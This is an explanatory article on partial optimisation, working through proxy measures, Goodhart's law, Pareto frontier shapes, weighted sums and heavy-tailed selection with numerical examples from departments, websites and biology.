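# Optimising some goals at the expense of the others

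## Targeted goals, neglected goals and the whole

Partial optimisation is the pursuit of some goals out of a larger set that all matter. It is common where people try to raise a score. For example, schools focus on test results, governments on gross domestic product, and people who want to be healthy on their daily step count. Economists and decision theorists study how this affects the chosen goals, the neglected ones and the whole. Concentrating on some goals can be harmless, or even the best choice, but it can also leave everyone worse off than if they had never started.

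In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department whose members want to do good research. Good research is hard to score, so the head of department counts publications. At first this does some good, perhaps because people write up results they had left unpublished. But staff have limited time, and after a while the easiest way to produce more papers is to put less work into each one. They end up flooding the journals with variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. This can happen without anyone lying, since every paper exists and the count is correct.

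### The terms

*Overall value* is how good an outcome is, judged by every goal that matters. Neth takes his model from the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. He describes an outcome by n numbers, one for each feature that matters. For the department, these would include the number of papers, their significance and their originality. Overall value is a function u of all n numbers.

The *targeted goals* are the k features (k < n) that somebody measures, rewards or pursues. The other n − k features are the *remainder*. A *proxy* is a stand-in for overall value. For example, a department that judges each year by publications alone uses a proxy with k = 1.

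The *feasible set* contains all the outcomes that resources and circumstances allow. For the department, these are all the combinations of volume and quality that its staff could produce in the hours they have. Each goal's *lower bound* is the lowest level to which it can fall. The *frontier* (also called the Pareto frontier) consists of the feasible outcomes from which improving any goal would worsen another. A department that has not reached the frontier has slack, and could publish more without lowering quality by, say, abolishing a useless committee. Once it reaches the frontier, it can publish more only by doing worse on another goal.

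The function u presupposes some correct way of trading significance against volume, and Neth sets aside the question of where that would come from. Much of the argument doesn't need the full function, though. We need only a ranking of the two outcomes to judge whether the department ended up worse than it began, and a numerical scale to judge how much worse.

### Three kinds of proxy

Neth distinguishes three ways a proxy can differ from overall value. A *subset proxy*, such as the publication count, depends on only some of the goals. A *mis-weighted proxy* includes all the goals but weights them wrongly. For example, if overall value is αx + βy and nobody knows α and β, people may simply add x and y. A *correlated proxy* measures something that nobody values in itself but that people believe goes along with what they do value. A head of department who counted the hours that office lights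 stay on would be using a correlated proxy.

A subset proxy is in a sense the extreme case of wrong weights, since leaving a goal out of a sum amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The omitted goals can drop by any amount without changing the score, whereas a large enough drop in a goal with a wrong but nonzero weight still shows up in it.

Falsification and chance correlation can look like partial optimisation. If staff list papers that nobody wrote, the record changes but the research does not, and an auditor can catch them. An auditor would find nothing false in the records of the department with forty near-identical papers. Chance correlation matters when, for example, a dean promotes whoever published most last year. Part of that person's lead was probably luck, so next year's count will probably disappoint, even though nobody has sacrificed significance or anything else to reach the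 top. Partial optimisation in the sense used here requires neither fraud nor luck, only that people put their effort into what is scored.

### What happens to the remainder, and when it is a loss

When someone improves the targeted goals, the neglected goals can get worse, stay the same or improve. A comment on the online essay *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example in which the neglected goal stays the same at first and then gets worse. Overall value is x + 2y, and the two goals share a budget, x + y ≤ 20. At the start, x = 2 and y = 10, so the value is 22. Someone who hasn't noticed that y matters then starts to raise x. Until x reaches 10, the budget has room for the increase, so y stays at 10 and the value rises to 30. After that, each additional unit of x displaces a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. When x reaches 20, y is 0 and the value is 20, which is lower than at the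 start.

Whether a fall in the remainder does harm depends on what the neglected goal was worth compared with what replaced it. If y is the target instead in the same example, and x is neglected, the push ends at y = 20 and x = 0. The remainder again falls to zero, but overall value is 40, the highest the budget allows.

Work on a targeted goal can happen to help the neglected ones too. In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), the economist Roland McKean imagined a machinery firm whose delivery department is choosing between rail, air freight and its own trucks. If it picks trucks because they deliver parts cheaply, the firm can also paint advertisements on their sides, which helps another department in a way the delivery department didn't consider.

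Whether maximising the proxy did harm depends on what the result is compared with. *Loss against the best* is the best attainable overall value minus the overall value reached by maximising the proxy. *Loss against the start* is the overall value before optimisation minus that same reached value. Neth calls these ideal and actual proxy loss, respectively. Because the starting point is feasible, the loss against the start cannot exceed the loss against the best, and it can be negative even when the loss against the best is positive.

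Neth's example shows this. It has two goals, x (say, happiness) and y (say, beauty), and overall value is their sum. The feasible set is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither goal below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The figures below start from x = 2 and y = 2.

| Outcome | x | y | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x as high as it can go with y untouched | 4 | 2 | 6 |
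| x at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Best feasible outcome | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

Maximising x leaves overall value at 4.25, about 2.4 below the best value of 6.64 but 0.25 above the starting value of 4. Someone who compared only the first and last states would call the policy a modest success and miss that it had been much more successful halfway through, before the last quarter-unit of x reduced y by two units.

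The result reverses when the starting point is better. From x = 3 and y = 3, overall value begins at 6, and maximising x lowers it to the same 4.25. That is still 2.4 below the best possible value, but it is now also 1.75 below the start. The proxy and the feasible set are the same in both cases, and only the starting point differs. So a partial target that helps in a neglected place can do damage in one that was already doing fairly well, and evidence from the neglected place won't show this.

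Despite these risks, people often target a subset of goals because measuring the rest costs too much. Neth shows that if finding out and maximising overall value costs c, it beats maximising the proxy only when c is less than the loss against the best, about 2.4 in the example. A third option is to leave things alone. From the start at (3, 3), the most that anyone could gain is 0.64, so if full measurement costs more than that, the department does best to measure nothing and carry on as before.

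Attention is limited as well. McKean remarked that everything a firm might buy, from pianos to gumdrops, competes for the same money, and no purchasing agent can weigh all of it at once. Large organisations therefore delegate, giving each office a narrower question than the one the whole organisation faces. Contracts narrow the goals further, because the parties can enforce only terms that they can both check. For example, an employer can write "twelve papers in three years" into an agreement, but would find it hard to enforce "papers that people will still read in twenty years".

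### From suboptimisation to Russell's remark

Economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, met the problem in the early days of operations research, the use of scientific method to choose among means to an end. Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division from 1948 to 1961, complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (Hitch, 1953) that analysts took great care over their calculations but hardly any over what they were maximising. They tended to adopt the first plausible measure of success that came to mind. He wrote that an analyst who calculates with the wrong criterion is answering the wrong question.

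Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, gave an example from anti-submarine warfare. A navy that judges its formations by the probability of keeping enemy submarines from getting through the screen of escorts can score very well by keeping every ship in harbour. If that is forbidden, the best score comes from extremely dense screens. But dense screens mean few screens, so too little shipping may get across the Atlantic, which was the reason for having escorts. The analyst can keep adding constraints, but Hitch advised his colleagues to distrust any criterion that needs this much patching. He also doubted that it would work to find the best formation for attack, then the best one for defence, and somehow combine the two.

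Hitch did not mean "suboptimisation" as an accusation, though the word has since come to sound like one. He thought that analysts had to cut problems down to a workable size, and the main point of his 1953 article was that they could still reach valid conclusions if they chose criteria consistent with higher-level aims. McKean, elaborating on Hitch, described how that consistency breaks down. A sales department maximises sales per dollar of selling expense, a production department minimises cost per unit, and a foreman minimises rejects. Each improves by its own test, but the firm may lose profits. Neither man found a general way to avoid this. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, quotes their joint book of 1960, in which they conceded that no all-purpose criterion exists, because the right test depends on which alternatives are available, what must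 be taken as given and what can be measured.

Hitch's analyst picks a bad criterion for his own calculation, whereas Steven Kerr, a management scholar, wrote about what happens when one person sets the criterion and other people respond to it. He published his article in 1975. The updated version, Kerr (1995), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, opens with the observation that monkeys, rats and human beings find out which activities bring rewards and then do those, or at least pretend to, often neglecting nearly everything else. This section concerns that neglect rather than the pretending, which is falsification. Kerr used universities as one of his examples. In a passage that the blog post *On folly of universities* (2013) reproduces, he wrote that society hopes teachers will not neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications. A London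 School of Economics (LSE) blog post (2021) makes a similar complaint about research itself, arguing that universities reward publications while hoping for scientific ideas, and blames this partly on the race to climb international rankings.

Kerr meant "reward" broadly. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that much of the later literature on accounting and control reduced his reward system to incentive pay and neglected the other ways firms shape behaviour. Pay for measured tasks has its own theory, but a department can also draw people away from its seminars by praising and promoting them for other work, without paying anyone a bonus.

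Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, made the observation now known as Goodhart's law. In its popular form, the law says that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. People use the law loosely, and *All I know is Goodhart* separates a weak reading from a strong one. On the weak reading, a proxy differs from the real objective. On the strong reading, pushing the proxy far enough harms the real objective, as when a nail factory that measures its output by the number of straight pieces of metal produces more and more metal and fewer nails. The strong reading does not follow from the weak one. In the swapped example above, the proxy left out half of what mattered and still led to the best outcome. The law also covers more than subset proxies, since fraud and luck can spoil a measure too.

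The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the idea in compact mathematical form in an online discussion about artificial intelligence that Neth quotes. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, Russell wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the solution. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell claimed only that this happens often, and an extreme value could in principle be a high one. The theorem that Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is more definite. It gives conditions under which every neglected goal ends up at its lower bound.

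## How the shape of the frontier sets the price of focus

While a department has slack, such as a useless committee it could abolish, it can do better on the targeted goal without doing worse on the others. In *What is Strategy*, Michael Porter (1996) describes a "productivity frontier" made up of all the best practices at a given time. He argues that Japanese firms were once so far ahead of their rivals in operational effectiveness that they could offer both lower costs and better quality. A rival that was sacrificing quality to save money at the time was probably inside the frontier, and could have improved both its quality and its costs.

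Studies collected by Parast, Golgeci and Golmohammadi (2025) in *Balancing Operational Efficiency and Service Quality* disagree about how often firms must trade one goal for another. A meta-analysis of 64 papers by Rosenzweig and Easton found that manufacturers generally don't face trade-offs between quality, delivery, flexibility and cost, though results varied with study design. But a survey of 135 retail bankers linked higher productivity to worse service. Two airline studies, one of the ten largest US carriers and one of Australian carriers, suggest how both findings could be right. In both studies, airlines could improve on several measures at once when they were far from the limits of their assets, but faced trade-offs close to those limits. In Parast and colleagues' own test on US airlines, efficiency and service quality each seemed to reduce the other's contribution to profit, but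 the effect was not statistically significant.

Comparisons between firms are weak evidence about trade-offs within a firm. A well-run airline will often beat a badly run one on both cost and service, but this shows little about what the well-run airline would have to give up to cut its costs further.

### One budget, four goals

Once the slack is gone, the goals compete for the same budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a website that ranks content for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited screen space. The designers target revenue and engagement quality because diversity is costly to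 measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

We can read the constraint as giving the site 100 units of attention to share out, with each goal's level equal to the square root of the units it gets. Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being. This uses all 100 units (1 + 1 + 49 + 49). The designers then raise the first two goals equally, and the other two fall equally to make room. No goal can go below zero.

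| Outcome | Targeted goals, total | Remainder, total | Overall value | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 14 | 16 | 0.14 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 12.81 | 18.81 | 0.47 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 7.48 | 19.48 | 1.60 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 0 | 14.14 | no finite value |

The *exchange rate* in the last column is how much of the neglected goals the site gives up for one more unit of the targeted goals, which is the steepness of the frontier at that point. If the targeted goals are at a and the neglected ones at b, the constraint is a² + b² = 50. A small change along the frontier therefore satisfies 2a·da + 2b·db = 0, so b falls by a/b for each unit that a rises.

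Since all four goals count equally, overall value rises while the exchange rate is below 1 and falls once it is above 1. Going from the start to the balanced point, the site gains 8 units of the targeted goals and loses 4 of the others. From there to (7, 7, 1, 1), it gains 4 units of the targeted goals and loses 8 of the others. The last step has by far the worst exchange rate, because the site loses its last 2 units of diversity and well-being and gains only 0.14 of revenue and engagement quality.

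Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same thing in terms of the budget. They define a goal's *sensitivity* as the overall value that a small extra unit of budget would add if spent on that goal. Here it is 1/(2s) for a goal at level s. At the start, sensitivity is 1/2 for the targeted goals and 1/14 for the neglected ones, so moving a little budget from the neglected goals to the targeted ones adds seven times as much value as it removes. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all the sensitivities are equal, and no small transfer raises overall value. In the researchers' plots for their own version of the site, overall value rose, levelled off and then fell, whichever pair of goals they targeted.

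Suppose the site had instead started at (1, 1, 5, 5), which uses only 52 of the 100 units. It could reach (5, 5, 5, 5) by putting the 48 unused units into revenue and engagement quality, leaving the other two goals unchanged. Overall value would rise from 12 to 20. Someone watching only the targeted goals would see their total rise from 2 to 10 in both cases, even though losses in the other two goals offset half of that gain in the first case.

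The loss from fully optimising only some goals depends on how many are targeted. If the site shares 100 units equally among k targeted goals, each reaches 10/√k and their sum is 10√k. Sharing among all n goals gives 10√n, so maximising k of them yields √(k/n) of the best total. With four goals, targeting one yields 50 per cent of the best total, two yield 71 per cent (14.14 out of 20) and three yield 87 per cent. With a hundred goals, 25 must be targeted to reach half the best total.

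The square root comes from the particular constraint. If a goal's level is instead its share of the budget raised to some power r between 0 and 1, the fraction is (k/n)^(1−r). With r = 0.9, returns diminish only slightly, and targeting two goals out of four still yields 93 per cent of the best total. With r = 0.1, it yields 54 per cent, because concentrating the budget on two goals instead of spreading it evenly over four raises those two by only 7 per cent and reduces the others to zero.

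### Straight and inward frontiers

The exchange rate rises in the four-goal example because of diminishing returns. The first unit of attention lifts a goal from 0 to 1, and the hundredth lifts it from 9.95 to 10. A frontier with this property bulges outward, away from zero. (Biologists and engineers talk about "convex" and "concave" frontiers, but they don't agree on which is which, so "outward" and "inward" are safer.)

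If each unit of budget spent on a goal adds the same amount to it, the frontier is straight. With two goals and x + y = 10, the exchange rate is 1 everywhere and the sum stays at 10, so someone who values the two goals equally loses nothing by concentrating on one. If one goal is worth more than the other, as in the earlier example with a value of x + 2y, one end of the frontier is its best point and the other its worst.

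Returns can also increase. Suppose someone has ten hours to divide between two goals, and each goal's level, x or y, is the square of the hours spent on it. The frontier is then √x + √y = 10, which curves inward. Five hours on each goal give 25 + 25 = 50, while ten hours on one give 100 + 0 = 100. The exchange rate falls as x rises, from 1 at the balanced point to 1/4 at (64, 4) and zero at the end, so the more someone has already concentrated on x, the less y they give up for each further unit of x.

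Pushing a partial target here lowers overall value before raising it, the reverse of what happens in the four-goal example. From (4, 64), where the sum is 68, raising x lowers the sum to 50 at the balanced point and then raises it to 100. Someone who reviewed this policy halfway would find overall value at its lowest and might well abandon it, whereas someone who reviewed the website's policy halfway would find overall value near its peak and might well continue.

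Overheads are one source of inward frontiers. *Species matter for predicting the functioning of evolving microbial communities* (2019) models microbes that divide their resources among enzymes. With a straight trade-off, a microbe that splits its resources equally between two enzymes grows half as fast on each food as a specialist. The model then adds a penalty for generalism, such as the resources needed to maintain the machinery for several enzymes, and the generalist grows less than half as fast on each. With this penalty, communities of generalists that could not evolve did worse overall than specialists, and populations that started out as specialists stayed that way. People have similar overheads. A mathematician who spends half the day in meetings, and needs an hour to get back into a proof after each one, will make less than half a full day's progress on it.

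A small difference in the frontier's shape can decide whether specialists or generalists dominate. In a simulation of early enzymes, *The Evolution of Enzyme Specificity in the Metabolic Replicator Model* (2011) found that specialists made up more than 80 per cent of the population when the frontier curved inward past a certain threshold. On the other side of the threshold generalists dominated, and making the frontier bulge further outward hardly changed their numbers. The threshold shifted when the molecules moved around more, and specialists then won even on some frontiers that bulged outward.

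### When every goal has to be present

So far, overall value has been a sum. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls weighted sums "fully compensatory", because a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for any loss on another. This is plausible for two sources of income but not for food and water. When at least some of every goal is needed, a product or a minimum describes overall value better, and the case for specialising on an inward frontier disappears. The table shows three points on √x + √y = 10, each scored in four ways.

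| Outcome | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (25, 25) | 50 | 10 | 625 | 25 |
| (64, 4) | 68 | 10 | 256 | 4 |
| (100, 0) | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The specialist's outcome scores twice as high as the balanced one under the sum, but zero under the product or the minimum. Under the sum of square roots, every point on the frontier scores the same, because the diminishing returns in what people value exactly cancel the increasing returns to effort. So to decide whether to specialise, we need to know how quickly further gains on the same goal lose value, as well as the shape of the frontier. On the website's outward frontier, using a product makes a partial target look even worse. The product rises from 49 at the start to 625 at the balanced point, then falls back to 49 at (7, 7, 1, 1) and ends at zero.

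*When Goodharting is optimal* attributes much of the fear of partial targets to diminishing returns. The post describes a robot that earns reward for standing in one of two squares but doesn't know which one. If each turn in the correct square is worth as much as the last, the robot does best to stay in the likelier square forever, even if it is only slightly likelier. With mildly diminishing returns, it does best to keep going back to both. The post argues that human values are more like the second case, since a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be as good as one with both.

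The answer changes again when several people share the work. Suppose two people each face √x + √y = 10. If both divide their time equally between x and y, together they produce (50, 50), and the product is 2,500. If one works only on x and the other only on y, they produce (100, 100), and the product is 10,000. *Modeling functional specialization of a cell colony* (2018) proves a similar result for cells that divide reproduction and survival between them. The colony needs both, because its success is the product of the two, but when the trade-offs within each cell curve inward, the best arrangement has every cell specialise, with at most one exception. *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis* (2014) applies the same reasoning to bacteria that must cope with two environments. A mixture of specialists does better on average than any single type when the frontier curves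 inward, while a generalist does better when it curves outward.

This only works if the specialists have different targets. If the two people above are both judged only on x, they produce (200, 0) and the product is zero. A department can get more research and more teaching by letting some staff concentrate on each, but if it promotes everybody for publications, they all specialise in research. One person can sometimes get the same benefit by alternating, for example by teaching one term and doing research the next, if neither goal has to be met all the time.

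### What weighted sums miss

One remedy for a neglected goal is to add it to the score and adjust its weight until the balance looks right. This works on a frontier that bulges outward, where a small error in the weights changes the outcome only slightly. For example, if the frontier for two goals is x² + y² = 100, equal weights select (7.07, 7.07), and weights of 0.51 and 0.49 select (7.21, 6.93).

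On the straight frontier x + y = 10, all points score the same under equal weights, while weights of 0.51 on x and 0.49 on y make (10, 0) the best point. On the inward frontier √x + √y = 10, the same weights make (100, 0) the best point, and swapping them makes (0, 100) the best. No choice of weights makes the middle of either frontier the single best point. On the inward frontier, if the weights add up to 1, the balanced point (25, 25) always scores 25. One goal must have a weight of at least a half, so the extreme point that maximises that goal scores at least 50.

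Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explained this geometrically, though they described the fact as well known. On a graph of the two goals, outcomes with the same weighted sum form a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising means sliding the line away from zero until it touches the feasible set for the last time. If the frontier bulges outward, the last contact is where the exchange rate matches the slope. On a stretch that curves inward, there is also a point where the two match, but the frontier lies beyond the line on both sides, so that point has the lowest weighted sum of any nearby point on the frontier. The line can slide further until it reaches an end of the stretch or some other part of the frontier.

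*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the general result for engineers who decide where to put material in a structure. If every weight is positive, maximising the weighted sum always leads to a point on the frontier. But some set of weights is guaranteed to lead to any given frontier point only if the frontier has no inward stretches, and the paper notes that many applications don't meet this condition. Weighted sums can also miss frontier points when the options are separate items on a list.

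If overall value really is a weighted sum, missing these points does no harm, because nobody would want them. But when people use a weighted sum as a convenient substitute for something closer to a product, the best outcome may lie in the middle of a stretch of the frontier that curves inward, where adjusting the weights can't reach it.

Machine-learning researchers who want a model to reduce two kinds of error at once usually train it to minimise a weighted sum of the two. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) calls this the default method for training one model on several tasks. *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) gives a small example in which it fails. Two models were trained on the same pair of errors with the same procedure. With the first model, changing the weight moved the result smoothly between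 compromises. With the second, every run landed in one of two clusters, and in each cluster the model largely ignored one of the errors. Changing the weight only changed how many runs landed in each cluster. Researchers usually plot just the total error, so they may conclude that the weight is "sensitive" and spend more time tuning it.

*Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) points out that a weighted sum can still lead to a point on an inward stretch if the search stops early at an outcome that is merely better than its close neighbours. In the structures it studies, the inward stretches occur where two curves of locally best designs cross, and a search can follow one of these curves past the crossing and get stuck there. This is useful to an engineer who wants to map the frontier, but it depends on the search failing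 to find the true maximum.

### Telling the shapes apart

Degrave and Korshunova think it is impossible to draw the frontier in any practical machine-learning problem, because doing so would be much harder than the original task. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls weighted sums problematic for anyone who doesn't know the frontier's shape in advance. A department with two or three goals is better placed, because it can look at what happened when it shifted effort between them in the past.

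The most direct evidence of the frontier's shape is the exchange rate at several points. If each extra paper requires giving up more teaching than the last one did, the frontier probably bulges outward, and if each requires giving up less, it probably curves inward. But the department has to leave out the period when it still had slack. In the earlier example with the budget x + y ≤ 20, x could at first rise without reducing y, but later each extra unit of x reduced y by one unit. Someone who included the slack period would see a rising exchange rate and infer that the frontier bulges outward, when it is straight.

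Another test is to compare people who divide their time with people who don't. Suppose one lecturer only teaches, a second only does research, and a third spends half the week on each. The frontier bulges outward if the third achieves more than half as much as each specialist, and curves inward if she achieves less than half. The three would need to be about equally able, which is hard to arrange, since people tend to specialise in what they are good at. Long preparation and frequent switching also suggest an inward curve, whereas a task whose easiest gains come first suggests an outward one.

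When a computer does the optimising, the analyst can vary the weights and see which outcomes result. If the outcomes jump between extremes with nothing in between, the frontier may curve inward. But *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) notes that evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced points, so the analyst may just have tried too few weights. To find out, the analyst can require one goal to reach a level inside the gap and maximise the other. If the result falls short of a straight line between the outcomes on either side, the frontier curves inward there.

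Even a good answer may hold only locally. According to Degrave and Korshunova, most frontiers curve outward in some places and inward in others. On such a frontier, gradually changing the weights moves the outcome smoothly along one outward stretch, then makes it jump across an inward stretch to the next outward one. Years of small, harmless adjustments are therefore poor evidence that the next one will also have a small effect.

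## Choosing from a list: when compromise is cheap and when it is costly

Some decisions involve choosing one option from a list rather than dividing a budget. A department hires one of 1,000 applicants, or a foundation funds one of 1,000 proposals, and each option has a fixed score on every goal. Choosing the applicant with the most papers doesn't make her a worse teacher, so whether the department ends up with a bad teacher depends on how teaching and research are correlated among the applicants.

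### What the neglected goals get

Suppose a department has four goals and scores 1,000 applicants on each, with the scores independent of one another. Each score follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with about two thirds of scores between −1 and 1. The department adds each applicant's scores on the first two goals and picks the applicant with the highest total. The best of 1,000 standard normal scores is about 3.24 on average. The sum of two scores is √2 times as spread out as a single score, so the winner's total on the first two goals averages about 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. The other two goals played no part in the choice, so her expected total on them is 0, the same as any other applicant's.

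If the department adds up all four goals instead, the totals are twice as spread out as a single score, and the winner gets about 6.48, or 3.24 on each pair. Judging by only two of the goals therefore yields 71 per cent of the best total, the same fraction as for the website that spent its budget on two goals out of four. But the website's neglected goals fell to zero, their lower bound, while the department's stay at their average, so the department still does better than it would by drawing lots.

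Correlation between the two pairs' totals changes this. If the totals are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ, applicants who score 4.58 above the mean on the first pair score, on average, ρ × 4.58 above the mean on the second. With a correlation of −0.5, they average 2.29 below the mean on the second pair.

| Correlation between the pairs | Targeted pair | Neglected pair | Overall value | Overall value when choosing by all four |
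|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.58 | −2.29 | 2.29 | 4.58 |
| 0 | 4.58 | 0 | 4.58 | 6.48 |
| 0.5 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.88 | 7.94 |

Even with the negative correlation, the partial choice beats choosing at random, but only because the pairs are equally spread out. If the neglected pair varied more than twice as widely as the targeted one, it would fall by more than 4.58, and the department would have done better to choose at random. A longer list would then make the result worse, because the expected loss on the neglected pair grows in the same proportion as the gain on the targeted one. Both scale with the expected best score, which is about 1.54 for ten standard normal scores and about 4.86 for a million.

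*Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (Cunningham, 2023) works out the general case for technology companies, which choose product changes and items to recommend by their effects on several metrics. Cunningham supposes that a company accepts every item whose weighted score x₁ + wx₂ passes a threshold, where w is the weight on the second metric, and that the number of accepted items is the same for every w. If the two metrics are jointly normal, the outcomes the company can reach by varying w form part of an ellipse with the same shape as the cloud of items. A strong positive correlation makes the ellipse narrow. Cunningham calls this a "tight" trade-off, because the company would accept much the same items under any sensible weights. If the correlation is weak or negative, the trade-off is "loose", and the weights matter a lot.

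He expects trade-offs to be looser higher up in a company, because an algorithm only picks items, while top management can move staff between teams. Switching metrics would then change how staff are divided among teams more than what each team does. He supports this with drawings rather than a proof.

Earlier selection can also create a negative correlation. Suppose research and teaching are independent among all applicants, and a committee shortlists the top 1 per cent by their total. The correlation on the shortlist is then about −0.82, because a weak teacher could only make the list by being a very strong researcher. If the head of department picks from the shortlist by research alone, she loses about 0.8 units of teaching, on average, for each extra unit of research. She might conclude that good researchers make bad teachers, even though the two abilities are unrelated among applicants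 as a whole.

### Why the best all-rounder usually wins with normal scores

*Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains why the tallest people aren't the best basketball players and the fastest servers aren't the best tennis players, even if too much height or serving speed does no harm. In its example, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. The ten are probably close to average in conscientiousness because there are so few of them. The 500 could easily include someone two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and that person would be richer than someone four above average in intelligence but only average in conscientiousness.

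The same thing happens when you choose from a list of 1,000 options with two goals. The option that is best on the first goal scores about 3.24 on it and 0 on the second. The option with the best total averages about 2.29 on each. Choosing the best total therefore loses 0.95 on the first goal and gains 2.29 on the second, so compromise sacrifices relatively little.

This follows from how quickly a normal curve falls. Its height at a score x is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so options near (3, 3) are about e⁹, or 8,000, times as common as options near (6, 0), though both total 6. A high total is therefore far more likely to come from two good scores than from one very high score.

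### Heavy tails

Scores are *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are common enough for a few options to score far higher than the rest. For example, suppose an option has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring 100 on each of two goals, independently, and otherwise scores 1. Among 1,000 options, about 20 score 100 on exactly one goal. Each option has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring 100 on both, so the list contains such an option about 10 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the best total is 101, and the winner scores 100 on one goal and 1, the lowest possible score, on the other.

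*Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, a 2024 post by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, shows the effect in a simulation of choosing among ways to help wild animals, each scored for popularity and effectiveness. The frontier is wide and bulges outward when both scores are normal, curves inward when both are lognormal, and looks nearly straight when one is normal and the other lognormal. A score is lognormal if its logarithm is normal, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. The post concludes that people who face heavy tails on several goals should consider a "barbell strategy" of taking one or more options that are each extreme on a single goal.

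The shape of the curves connecting equally common options explains the simulation's results. If the height of each score's distribution is proportional to e^(−xᵃ), two options are equally common when xᵃ + yᵃ is the same for both. The curves are circles when a = 2 and straight lines when a = 1. When a = ½, they are the inward-bending curves of constant √x + √y from the two-goal example in the previous section. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* draws such curves and shows that they change from bending outward to bending inward as the tails get heavier. With a = ½, an option near (200, 0) is about 350 times as common as one near (100, 100).

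Normal scores give what the post calls a fairly large frontier, but they don't put more options on it than other distributions do if the scores on the two goals are independent. Suppose the options are sorted from best to worst on the first goal. The kth option is on the frontier only if it scores best on the second goal among the first k options, and the chance of that is 1/k. A list of 1,000 options therefore has an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, on the frontier. This argument uses only ranks, and its result agrees with *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018), which gives logarithmic growth whenever the two scores are independent.

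The frontier can consist of the same options in both cases. If we replace every score x with eˣ, normal scores become lognormal, but every option keeps its rank on each goal. The table shows this change for three typical options from the normal case.

| Option | Normal scores | Total | Lognormal scores | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the first goal | (3.24, 0) | 3.24 | (25.5, 1) | 26.5 | 25.5 |
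| Compromise | (2.29, 2.29) | 4.58 | (9.9, 9.9) | 19.7 | 97.5 |
| Best on the second goal | (0, 3.24) | 3.24 | (1, 25.5) | 26.5 | 25.5 |

The compromise has the highest total before the change and the lowest after it. Replacing only the second score gives the mixed case, in which the compromise becomes (2.29, 9.9). A straight line between the two extremes passes through (2.29, 8.2), so the compromise lies only a little outside it.

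Someone who can choose two options can also take both extremes (a barbell). With the lognormal scores, the barbell gives (26.5, 26.5), while two options like the compromise give only (19.7, 19.7), so the barbell is better even for someone who needs both goals. With the normal scores, the barbell gives (3.24, 3.24) and two compromises give (4.58, 4.58), so the barbell is worse. For someone who needs both goals but can choose only one option, the compromise is better in either case, as the product column shows.

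Heavy tails also limit what changing the weights can do. Only options at the corners of the cloud's outline can have the highest weighted sum. According to *Random Convex Hulls and Extreme Value Statistics* (2009), the outline of a normal cloud approaches an ellipse as options are added, and the expected number of corners is roughly 2√(2π ln N) for N options. This is about 13 for 1,000 options and 19 for a million, including corners where the scores are bad. *Asymptotics of the convex hull of spherical samples* (2014) proves that for clouds that look the same in every direction and have tails like a power law, the expected number of corners stays bounded however many options are added.

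### Can goals that nobody can compare share a chart?

niplav's post assumes that popularity and effectiveness can't be converted into each other. A commenter objects that somebody who really couldn't compare them should not draw them on one chart, because a chart already implies a comparison. If the axes had different ranges, the picture would look different, and so would the conclusion. The commenter thinks that people who care about two things will in practice find some way to put them on a common scale, even if it is only how much they care about each.

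However, changing the range of an axis does not turn an inward frontier into an outward one. If we measure effectiveness in thousands of animals instead of single animals, every point moves towards the axis in the same proportion, so a point that lay inside the straight line between two others still does. The new range can still affect which extreme looks better. The objection is stronger against curved scales, since a logarithmic axis would turn niplav's inward frontier back into an outward one.

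A chart can show how much value a compromise sacrifices only if equal distances along an axis are about equally valuable. The commenter accepts that heavy tails discourage compromise when overall value is roughly linear in both scores, but notes that the relationship may not be linear. For example, someone might want their project to be popular only up to a point and find any more attention uncomfortable, so the heavy tail of popularity would make no difference to them.

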